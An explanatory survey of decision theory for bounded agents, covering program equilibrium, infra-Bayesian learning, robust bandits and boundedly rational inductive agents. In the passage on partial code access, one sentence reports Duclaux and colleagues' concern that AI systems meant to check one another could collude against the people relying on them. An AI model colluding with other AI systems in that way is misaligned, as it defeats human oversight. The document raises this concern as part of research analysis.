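A more obvious way to predict a program is to run it. Suppose a program runs its opponent, with its own code as the opponent's input, and copies the result. If both players submit this program, each copy keeps running the other and neither finishes. Reflective oracles avoid this regress.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple fix. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of nested runs, which ends when one run cooperates without running its opponent. Each earlier run then copies that move, so both programs always cooperate.

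To find the expected number of nested runs, call it d. With probability ε there are none. Otherwise there is one, plus an expected d more inside it. So d = (1 − ε)(1 + d), which gives

d = (1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 0.05, the expected depth is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The chance of reaching a depth of 100 or more is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

The program resembles the tit for tat strategy for repeated games and is also slightly exploitable. A constant defector gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. When ε is 0.05, its average is 1.1, still much less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q on average, so full cooperation is its best response as long as ε is below one half. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the defector's average to 1.002 but raises the expected depth to 999.

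Oesterheld's program can cooperate with programs that rely on proofs. One such program cooperates if it can prove the statement "if this program cooperates, so does the opponent". Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so it cooperates if its opponent does. The proof-based program can easily prove the statement from this, so it cooperates, and Oesterheld's program then does too. Two copies of the proof-based program also cooperate. Their proofs don't need Löb's theorem, because the two halves of the statement are equivalent when the opponent is a copy.

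The repair fails with three players. If every program runs both of the others, each run starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones on average when ε is 0.05, so the number of runs can grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by treating the simulation as an imaginary repeated game. Each program uses a list of random numbers to determine which round it is in. A program in the first round moves immediately, while one in the fourth runs all the programs in rounds one to three and responds to what they did. It passes on shortened lists of random numbers, so the programs it runs are in earlier rounds and the process must end. Storing results avoids running the same program twice on the same input.

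If all the programs can read the same list of random numbers, this method can achieve any payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minimum in Tennenholtz's theorem, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. If each program has a separate list, the method can't achieve all the payoffs that comparing code can. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. The first can defect and take 14, but if both of the others hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

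Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one program's simulations. The simulations run by each of the other two pirates' programs then show the first pirate either always defecting or never defecting, independently of what the other's show. Even if each of the two hires a lawyer whenever its simulations show a defection, both hire one only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average, which is more than 10. If the others respond by defecting, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no method in a broad class of simulation-based methods can reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared random numbers.

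### When the code is hard to read

Proofs and simulations both require access to the other program. Oesterheld asks which real programs one can prove anything about, and Cooper and colleagues doubt that proving things about a large neural network is practical. To simulate the opponent's program, a player only needs to be able to run it, but must be sure that it is the program the opponent submitted.

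Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They proved that this information doesn't change the possible outcomes if both players can always change their program's move without changing what the other program observes. For example, testing a program on sample inputs achieves nothing if the program can recognise the tests and behave differently afterwards. When this condition holds, both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These results apply to equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs.

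They also ran experiments with eight programs, including FairBot and its mirror image. In one experiment, a program cooperated if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. Both players defected in every equilibrium when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared at 48%. The threshold depends on the set of programs and the kind of signal, but the experiment suggests that cooperation doesn't always require complete access to the code. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could cooperate against the people relying on them.

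Programs can also respond to each other by degrees. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player chooses a number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number, and with the other player's number multiplied by γ. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If a player near the midpoint raises its number a little, the other's probability of cooperating rises γ times as much as its own, so the player gains if 2γ is more than 1, that is, if γ is above one half. Above that value, selfish players who adjust their numbers step by step move towards cooperation. But when the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.

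### Which program to submit

Reading code changes what causal decision theory recommends, because a player's choice of program affects the other program, which reads it. A causal reasoner who expects to face FairBot can therefore submit FairBot too, much as it would bind itself to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction. Critch imagines two FairBots printing their moves at the same moment in separate rooms. Neither printout affects the other, so a causal reasoner who treated the printout, rather than the program, as the player's choice might conclude that FairBot should print "defect".

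This reasoning requires knowing what the other player will submit. If the other player submits a program that always defects, a player can do no better than to submit the same, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Lopsided arrangements like Alice and Bob's are equilibria too, and Oesterheld writes that "almost everything can happen".

Duclaux and colleagues tried to narrow the possibilities by simulating populations in which successful programs become more common. With their eight programs and full access to code, the equilibria fell into three groups, where both players always cooperated, did so 11/18 of the time, or never did. Every population they started from a random mixture ended up fully cooperative. When they assumed the opposite answer to the open question about short proofs of consistency, about 96% did. This is some evidence that cooperation has an advantage, but it comes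 from a small set of programs that the researchers chose. The simulations also rely on repeated selection, which a single game doesn't have.

Even whether a program should exploit unconditional cooperators depends on which opponents it might face. Suppose an opponent tosses a coin to choose between submitting a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first. A program that defects against both gets 3 or 1, an average of 2. A program that cooperates with the first and defects against the second gets 2 or 3, an average of 2.5. Oesterheld describes a longer series of this kind, in which each program checks how its opponent would treat the one before. FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which might be a mistake if most opponents are simple programs that nobody designed for strategic purposes, but sensible against programmers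 who know this literature. A player therefore still needs credences about which programs the others will submit, and none of these theorems provides them.

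## Acting well when no hypothesis describes the world fully

A player who has to guess which program an opponent will submit may never have thought of the right one. Almost every agent has the same problem with the world as a whole. An agent must calculate a hypothesis's predictions to use it, so its hypotheses must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and often other agents that do even more computing. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed by AXRP (2021), therefore describes an agent as too big to fit into its own hypothesis class.

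### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The agent starts with a credence of one half in each. Every head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. If 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, there are ten more heads than tails, so the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the agent is 98% sure of the first hypothesis even though it is false.

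More data makes this worse. After 10,000 tosses, one side will often be ahead by 100, which makes the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Later the other side will take the lead, and the agent will become just as sure of the other hypothesis. If the agent is offered a 55-cent ticket before each toss that pays $1 when the coin lands on the side it picks, it will nearly always buy, losing on average 5 cents per ticket and nearly $500 over the 10,000 tosses. The agent never finds out that both hypotheses are bad, because Bayes' rule compares them only with each other.

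In a complicated world, the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is missing, so it can't simply add it, as it could here. Learning theorists usually turn to agnostic guarantees, under which the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class, whatever the environment. According to Kosoy and Pathak, such guarantees are hard to get once the learner's actions affect what it sees. In the simplest problems of this kind, they note, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so a hundred times as many strategies means ten times the regret.

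### Choosing by the worst case

Another approach is to use hypotheses that make fewer claims. With a credal set, an agent can express that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.9 without being more specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee, in which each member has a complete set of credences and the committee as a whole represents the agent's beliefs.

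Expected utility is no longer a single number, because each member of the committee calculates a different one. The maximin rule values an act by the lowest of them:

value(act) = min Σ P(state) × U(act, state), taking the minimum over all P in the credal set.

The agent then picks the act with the highest value. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences in 1989, much as Savage had derived expected utility.

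Suppose an agent must choose between 0.5 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens. It knows only that the chance of the event is between 0.3 and 0.9. A Bayesian who spreads credence evenly over that range values the ticket at 0.6 and takes it. The maximin agent values it at 0.3 and takes the sure 0.5.

A second ticket pays 1 if the event doesn't happen. Its chance of paying is between 0.1 and 0.7, so the maximin agent values it at 0.1 and refuses it too. The agent would still refuse both tickets if the sure payment were only 0.45. No single credence can justify both refusals, because under any credence at least one ticket is worth 0.5 or more. A buyer with a credal set turns down both $1 boxes in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example for the same reason.

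If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the tickets, it wins with probability one half, whatever the probability of the event, so it should prefer tossing the coin to a sure 0.45. A maximin agent, unlike an ordinary Bayesian, can therefore value a random mixture above every option in it, provided that nobody can predict the toss.

Anyone who is confident that the ticket is worth 0.6 on average knows more than "between 0.3 and 0.9" and should use a smaller set, so refusing the ticket is less timid than it looks.

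### Learning with partial hypotheses

The maximin rule alone doesn't explain how to learn. In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory that does. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she says the theory's purpose is to analyse learners that cannot assume the environment is in their hypothesis class.

Each hypothesis in this theory can be partial. For example, "every second digit in this sequence is 0" corresponds to the set of all probability distributions under which those digits are certain to be 0. It leaves the other digits open, so it can be true of a sequence that no program could predict. The agent can have ordinary credences in several partial hypotheses, and it then values an act by averaging the worst cases under each one. The agent still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which some partial description of the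 world is both true and informative enough to be useful.

Updating such hypotheses takes more care than it seems. Suppose an agent is in either world A or world B but has no probabilities for them. It will see a fair coin flipped, and if the coin lands heads, it must go left or right. The table shows the payoffs.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, and the agent goes left | 0 | 0.8 |
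| Heads, and the agent goes right | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Before the toss, planning to go left is worth 0.5 in world A and 0.4 in world B, while planning to go right is worth 0.75 and 0.2. Going left has the better worst case, 0.4 against 0.2, so the agent plans to go left. If the coin lands heads and the agent simply deletes the first row, going left has a worst case of 0 and going right has a worst case of 0.4, so it abandons its plan. Yet heads was equally likely in both worlds, so it gave no evidence about which one the agent is in.

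The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping a record of what each world would have paid if things had gone differently. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each possibility by a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b. It assigns a plan with payoff f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

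When the agent observes something, it multiplies the weight by the probability that μ gave to the observation. It then increases the offset by the expected payoff from everything the observation ruled out. In the example, both weights fall to 0.5, and the offsets become 0.5 for world A and 0 for world B. Going left is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in world A and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.4 in world B. These equal the values from before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan. Finally, the agent rescales all the values without changing their order.

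The drawback of this consistency is that the offset depends on the agent's payoffs, whereas a Bayesian can work out what to believe without knowing what it wants. An infra-Bayesian agent also goes on caring about possibilities it knows did not happen, as Wei Dai's updateless agent does. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues tested their program with a single distribution, and in four simple problems it behaved exactly like a Bayesian learner.

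### Newcomb's problem as a test

An ordinary hypothesis describes how the world responds to an agent's actions, but Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do in each situation. Kosoy and Appel represent this with a set of possible worlds, one for each policy the predictor might have foreseen. They assign the agent an infinite reward in any world where it does something the predictor did not foresee. Since the agent judges each option by its worst case, it ignores the worlds where this happens.

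| | Predictor foresaw "only box B" | Predictor foresaw "both boxes" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent therefore takes only box B. It never has to ask what would follow if its own program gave a different output, a question that functional decision theory leaves open.

Kosoy overstated the theory's success when she said in her 2021 interview with AXRP that it "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills box B only if she foresees that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it isn't. But in one world the theory considers, she predicts that an agent with this policy would take both boxes if box B were full. She therefore leaves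 box B empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Her prediction is wrong, but the agent never sees a full box B, so it never contradicts the prediction and never gets the infinite reward. The best policy therefore has a worst case of $1,000, no better than always taking both boxes.

This failure disappears if the predictor has a small chance of error. Box B is then sometimes full even though she expected the agent to take both boxes, and an agent that takes only box B proves her wrong and receives the infinite reward. Even a tiny probability of infinite reward means that this world can't be the worst case. Real predictors make mistakes, so the failure may matter little in practice. Still, it is strange for the right choice to depend on whether the predictor errs once in a trillion cases or never.

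Aryal and colleagues ran a version of the original Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box, $10 or nothing in the other, and a predictor of accuracy α. Taking one box is worth $10α on average and taking both $(11 − 10α), so one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent switched from two boxes to one at that accuracy. This is a modest test, because they told the agent the payoffs, the accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. An evidential reasoner would also have made the same choices.

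### Robust bandits

To find out how well an agent can learn with partial hypotheses, Kosoy turned to bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines. In each round the learner pulls one of several arms and receives a reward, so it has to balance trying arms out against using the one that seems best. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version with a credal set for each arm, which later papers call a robust bandit. The game has T rounds and an adversary:

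1. Before the first round, the adversary picks a true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. The hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm.
2. In each round, the learner picks an arm.
3. The adversary picks any distribution from that arm's credal set.
4. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and collects the reward that goes with it.

Let V* be the best worst-case expected reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis. Regret is what the learner missed compared with receiving V* in every round:

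R_T = T × V* − E[total reward].

Suppose one arm pays 0.5 on average and another pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, which the adversary can change every round. V* is 0.5, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 500. A learner that always pulls the second arm has a regret of 200 if the adversary always picks 0.3, and −400 if the adversary always picks 0.9. A learner that always pulls the first arm has no regret in either case, although in the second case it earns 400 less than it could have. Low regret here means that the learner earned at least about as much as the best arm guarantees on average, even if it could have earned more.

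Kosoy's thesis gave an algorithm with low regret for a large class of these problems, but no guarantee that a computer could run it in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a case with such a guarantee. In this case, each arm is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another. The balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both the arm and the outcome. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. For example, a shopkeeper might choose how much to advertise and then observe sales of tea and coffee. A hypothesis could fix the average total sales for each amount of advertising and leave the split between tea and coffee to the adversary.

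Their first algorithm plays in blocks of n rounds and maintains a region of outcomes that it considers possible, which starts small:

- It picks the arm with the best worst case within the region. If the region contains no possible outcome for some arm, it picks that arm instead, to learn about it.
- It pulls this arm n times and averages the outcomes.
- If the average lies outside the region, it stretches the region to include it.

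A small region leaves out bad outcomes, so the learner starts out optimistic and becomes more cautious only when the evidence requires it. If the adversary never uses some of its available outcomes, the learner never has to learn about them. Each stretch enlarges the region by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only with log n. A block that leads to a stretch can add up to about n to the regret, and any other block adds about √n. With the best choice of n, the total regret is roughly T^(2/3).

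The second algorithm checks the average after every round instead of waiting for a block to end, and moves on as soon as the outcomes are far enough from its prediction. This lowers the regret to roughly √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, though the actual bounds also include logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. No learner can improve on √T by more than such factors, because the model includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this limit was already known.

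The hard part of each decision is finding the arm with the best worst case, which is a maximum over minimums. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, and a known algorithm can then solve the problem in polynomial time. They also require an efficient learner's regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. Otherwise a learner could qualify as efficient by postponing an exponentially long calculation until it had played so many rounds that the calculation was short by comparison.

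The problem becomes NP-hard with any one of three small changes: replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the natural shape for proportions that add up to 1), letting the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or allowing slightly more complicated equations. In each case, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis would find it hard to identify the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which the best arm is easy to find once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

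These are worst-case results, so particular problems may be much easier. Still, it is discouraging that the simplex is intractable when the ball is not, because proportions, which form a simplex, are a very common kind of outcome. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, extends the regret bounds to problems in which actions also change the learner's situation, but it does not address how long the computation takes.

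### Experiments with traps

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In one experiment, the chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, and may change every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it at least 0.4 per round on average. At worst, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, its expected reward is 0.3 per round lower than the better arm's. A Bayesian who is sure that the first arm is better can fall short by 0.5, when the chances are 0.3 and 0.8. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with even credences over the two ranges would also pull the second arm, so the comparison depends on giving the Bayesian a bad prior.

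The main experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agents don't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes gives a reward of −1,000 instead. The published regrets imply that this happens on 1% of pulls and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. They either always choose the arm that currently looks best ("greedy") or use Thompson sampling.

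| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its credence in a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
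| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when nearly all the worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's, because it kept avoiding an arm that was almost certainly harmless.

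The result also depends heavily on the priors chosen. Pulling the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so an agent that knows which arm that is should pull it only if its credence in a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian who started with 50% credence in a risky world would presumably have been as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian with the wrong prior considered the true hypothesis but thought it unlikely, and a single catastrophe was enough to correct it. The experiment therefore tests a bad prior, not the situation that motivates the theory, in which none of the agent's hypotheses is true.

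Aryal and colleagues limit their claims to small problems with finitely many outcomes, in which actions don't change the agent's situation. They add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, which is much worse than the √T regret that Kosoy and Pathak proved for their linear case.

### How much caution, and which set

The most common objection to maximin is that almost any action could end in disaster. If the credal set includes a hypothesis in which a meteor strikes, every option has the same terrible worst case and the rule can't be used to choose between them. If some burdensome precaution would make the strike slightly less bad, the agent puts all its effort into that precaution.

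Infra-Bayesians reply that an agent can give a partial hypothesis an ordinary credence. Suppose it has credence 0.95 in a hypothesis on which two options are worth at least 0.6 and 0.5, and credence 0.05 in "anything could happen", on which both have a worst case of 0. Weighting these worst cases by credence gives the options values of 0.57 and 0.475, so their order doesn't change. A hypothesis on which the agent's choice makes no difference doesn't affect the ranking. This answers the objection as long as the agent has grounds for the 0.05. If it has none, the meteor goes back into the set of possibilities over which the agent takes the worst case.

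Caution can also prevent an agent from using what it sees. In the experiment with two ranges, the agent would keep pulling the second arm even if the first had paid more for years. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. An agent that also gave some credence to the hypothesis that each arm's chance of paying is fixed could learn from experience and still limit its losses if that hypothesis were false. What it can learn depends on the partial hypotheses it starts with.

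Some philosophers hold that an agent with no evidence about a statement should have a credal set, meaning a set of probability functions, whose values for that statement cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Rinard objects in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that in certain cases this makes it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose each member of the set starts out as if it were based on s earlier tosses of a coin, a of them heads. After h heads in n real tosses, it gives heads a probability of (a + h)/(s + n) on the next toss. If s can be any number, 90 heads in 100 tosses don't narrow the range, because a member that started with the equivalent of a million tails still gives heads a probability below 1 in 10,000. But if s is 2 for every member, the range starts at 0 to 1 and narrows to between 0.88 and 0.90. The agent can therefore be completely undecided about the first toss and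 still learn, provided that s isn't too large for any member.

Nothing in the theory determines that s should be 2. Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that hardly anyone believes in credences like a 0.50496847 chance of rain, so the only question left is how imprecise to be in a given case. That is a good answer to people who reject credal sets on principle, but it's hard to decide how imprecise to be. A maximin agent offered a sure 0.5 instead of the ticket takes the ticket if the lowest chance in its set is 0.51 and refuses it if the lowest is 0.49, so its choice can depend on exactly where the set's boundary lies, which is as hard to justify as an exact credence.

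## Learning to choose from experience: boundedly rational inductive agents

An infra-Bayesian agent needs at least one partial description of the world that is both true and useful. Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a theory in which the agent doesn't have to describe the world at all. Their agent considers rules for acting, each of which predicts how much reward following it will bring, and judges each rule by whether that reward arrives. The theory is meant to cover agents that can't finish their calculations, agents that others predict, and problems that refer to the agent's own choice.

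### Promises and tests

In each round, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite list of options. It chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards that the other options would have given, which the usual notion of regret depends on. The agent aims only for a high reward in the current round, even if its choice affects later problems.

In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Each hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward. In a 2023 AXRP interview, Oesterheld compared hypotheses to ten people advising someone who knows nothing about chess. One of them might say that a certain knight move gives a 60% chance of winning. The agent's hypothesis class could be all programs that run within some time limit.

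The first of the theory's two requirements is that the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of (estimate − reward) over all rounds may be positive for a while, but it must eventually stay below any given positive number. This requirement is weak on its own. An agent that always bets on digits of pi could meet it by alternating between estimates of 0 and 1, as long as half the digits are 1.

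The second requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent is said to reject a hypothesis in every round where this happens. It needs no reason to reject a hypothesis a finite number of times. To go on rejecting it forever, the agent must keep testing it, which means taking the option it recommends, and the tests must go badly. The hypothesis has a record,

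record = Σ (reward − promise), summed over the tests,

and this must fall without limit as the rejections continue. An agent that meets both requirements is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the agent can't just follow whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward. Suppose each option is a number, and the agent receives the number it picks. One hypothesis recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above one half, or the largest if none is above one half. If the agent happens to test the first hypothesis when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. Testing at random would remove this bias, but they don't want rationality to depend on a source of randomness. Having each hypothesis promise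 a reward in each round also removes the bias. The first hypothesis can correctly promise 0.4 in one round and 0.9 in the other, so the agent can't go on rejecting it.

### Digits of pi and the adversarial offer

Suppose that in each round t the agent chooses between a sure payment, which varies from round to round, and a payment equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. This means that after some point the agent's estimate is never below the sure payment.

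Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, and the record will rise by about 0.01 per test. So the agent must eventually stop rejecting this hypothesis too, and the same goes for hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimate is at least about the larger of one half and the sure payment.

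Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. It can do this without predicting the digits only if it takes the sure payment when it is above one half and the digit when it is below, with increasingly rare exceptions. An agent that repeatedly chooses between a remote digit and a sure 0.6 therefore learns to take the 0.6.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a BRIA must choose the safe option in nearly every round. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises the 1/2 that it pays is right in every test, so the BRIA's estimate must eventually be at least 1/2 in every round, and so must its average reward in the long run. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can take it only rarely. The offer leads to a contradiction for a logically omniscient agent because that agent compares the safe option with what the risky one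 would have paid, which the BRIA criterion doesn't use.

### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by describing an algorithm that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some virtual currency.

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
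3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, but the total the agent hands out per round must shrink towards zero. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total for round n is then about 1.64/n, even with infinitely many hypotheses.

Suppose two hypotheses compete in the auction for the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One recommends the safe option and promises 0.5, and the other recommends the risky option and promises 1. Both start with a wealth of 1 and receive 0.1/n after round n.

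| Round | Safe hypothesis bids | Risky hypothesis bids | Reward | Safe hypothesis's wealth afterwards | Risky hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| 83 | 0.5 | 0.4990 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.5002 |
| 84 | 0.5 | 0.5002 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.001 |

The risky hypothesis spends everything on its first bid and gets nothing back. It then saves its allowance until round 84, when it has just enough to outbid the safe hypothesis, and loses everything again. It next wins at around round 12,400, and each later wait is about 148 times as long as the one before. The agent never stops making this mistake, but the share of rounds in which it does approaches zero.

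The caps on bids keep the agent from overestimating its rewards. No hypothesis can lose more than it has received, so total bids can exceed total rewards by at most the money the agent has handed out. In the example, that is about 4 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0004 per round.

The allowances ensure that the second requirement is met. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid and still doesn't win, its wealth must be less than its promise, and so less than 1. If this keeps happening while its allowances add up to infinity, its losses in the rounds it won must also add up to infinity. Those rounds are its tests, so its record falls without limit.

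### The cost of running the auction

The agent can give a hypothesis no allowance until some later round and ignore it until then, so it never has to run infinitely many programs at once. If every hypothesis runs in quadratic time, the whole agent can run in quadratic time multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes, such as log log n. A logical inductor is much slower. Oesterheld attributes this to its search for fixed-point prices, whereas his auction only has to find the largest number in a list.

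The slowly growing factor limits how many hypotheses the agent can run, because it has to cover all of them. If the number of hypotheses grows like log₂ log₂ n, the agent will be comparing only about five after a billion rounds.

A BRIA needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it learns from, unless it nearly always estimates the maximum reward or has only one option. If it ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, because it would never take the recommended option.

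### What the agent is sure to earn

The argument about the safe option applies more generally. Suppose that in each round some option gives at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify both the option and that minimum reward. In the long run, a BRIA's average reward will then be at least the average of those minimums. So if a BRIA can always decline a bet, a bookmaker can profit from it only for a limited time or at a rate that shrinks to zero. This applies to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller of $1 boxes, for example.

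A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs look random to the agent, even if they are fully determined, like digits of pi. Payoffs look random in this sense if no rule within the agent's computing power can pick out in advance infinitely many rounds in which their average differs from the expected one. The rule may use anything the agent has been told, so the theorem doesn't cover a digit that the description of the options reveals. When such options are available, the agent learns to earn at least their expected average. With ordinary lotteries whose expected values are easy to calculate, it learns to pick the one with the highest expected value, so it ends up behaving like an expected utility maximiser, although it need not have credences.

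The theory also deals with one of Garrabrant's two obstacles, in which an agent that uses a logical inductor takes $5 instead of $10 every day. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of $10 is right in every test, so a BRIA can't keep rejecting it forever. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a post based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, says the auction solves this problem.

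The drawback of this solution is that the agent has to act on a hypothesis to test it. A logical inductor can test a new trader by giving it a tiny budget, with almost no effect on the prices, but a decision can't be divided up this way. Oesterheld's example in the AXRP interview is advice to exercise more, which nobody can evaluate without following it. If one of the hypotheses is disastrous, the agent will keep acting on it occasionally, forever. Such an agent would do badly with Aryal and colleagues' arm that sometimes loses 1,000, and the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can't lose more than 1 in any round.

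### Agreement with evidential decision theory

A BRIA that repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem learns to take only box B, because that option pays well whenever the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues report that BRIAs generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends. As far as they know, decision theorists have never given a formal account of where the conditional probabilities in such problems should come from. A BRIA relies instead on its own experience of the rewards from each option. It also never has to divide by zero, because it never stops testing options that some hypothesis predicts will do well.

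This probably means it inherits the termite letter problem. Among the rounds with a letter, the agent does better in those where it pays, so an agent that judges each choice by its immediate reward would learn to pay. The smoking lesion should cause less trouble, because the agent learns from its own results rather than from statistics about other smokers. It would give up smoking only if its own choices turned out to be correlated with the cancer.

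### Two learners in one game

When two BRIAs play the same game in every round, the criterion still guarantees each of them something. In the long run, each earns at least the most it could be sure of with a single fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, that is 1, which a player gets by always defecting. (To fit the theory, we can divide all the payoffs by 3.)

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, the traditional name for results showing that a game has a great many stable outcomes. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, some pair of BRIAs will settle on a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

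The construction for mutual cooperation works roughly like this. Both agents estimate 1.5 in every round, and in 90% of rounds they both cooperate. Each earns at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, so neither overestimates. They use the other rounds to test all hypotheses that promise more than 1.5, and while one agent tests, the other defects. A hypothesis that promises 3 for defecting then gets only 1, and one that recommends cooperating gets 0. Every test lowers the hypothesis's record by more than 0.5, so the agent has grounds to reject it forever.

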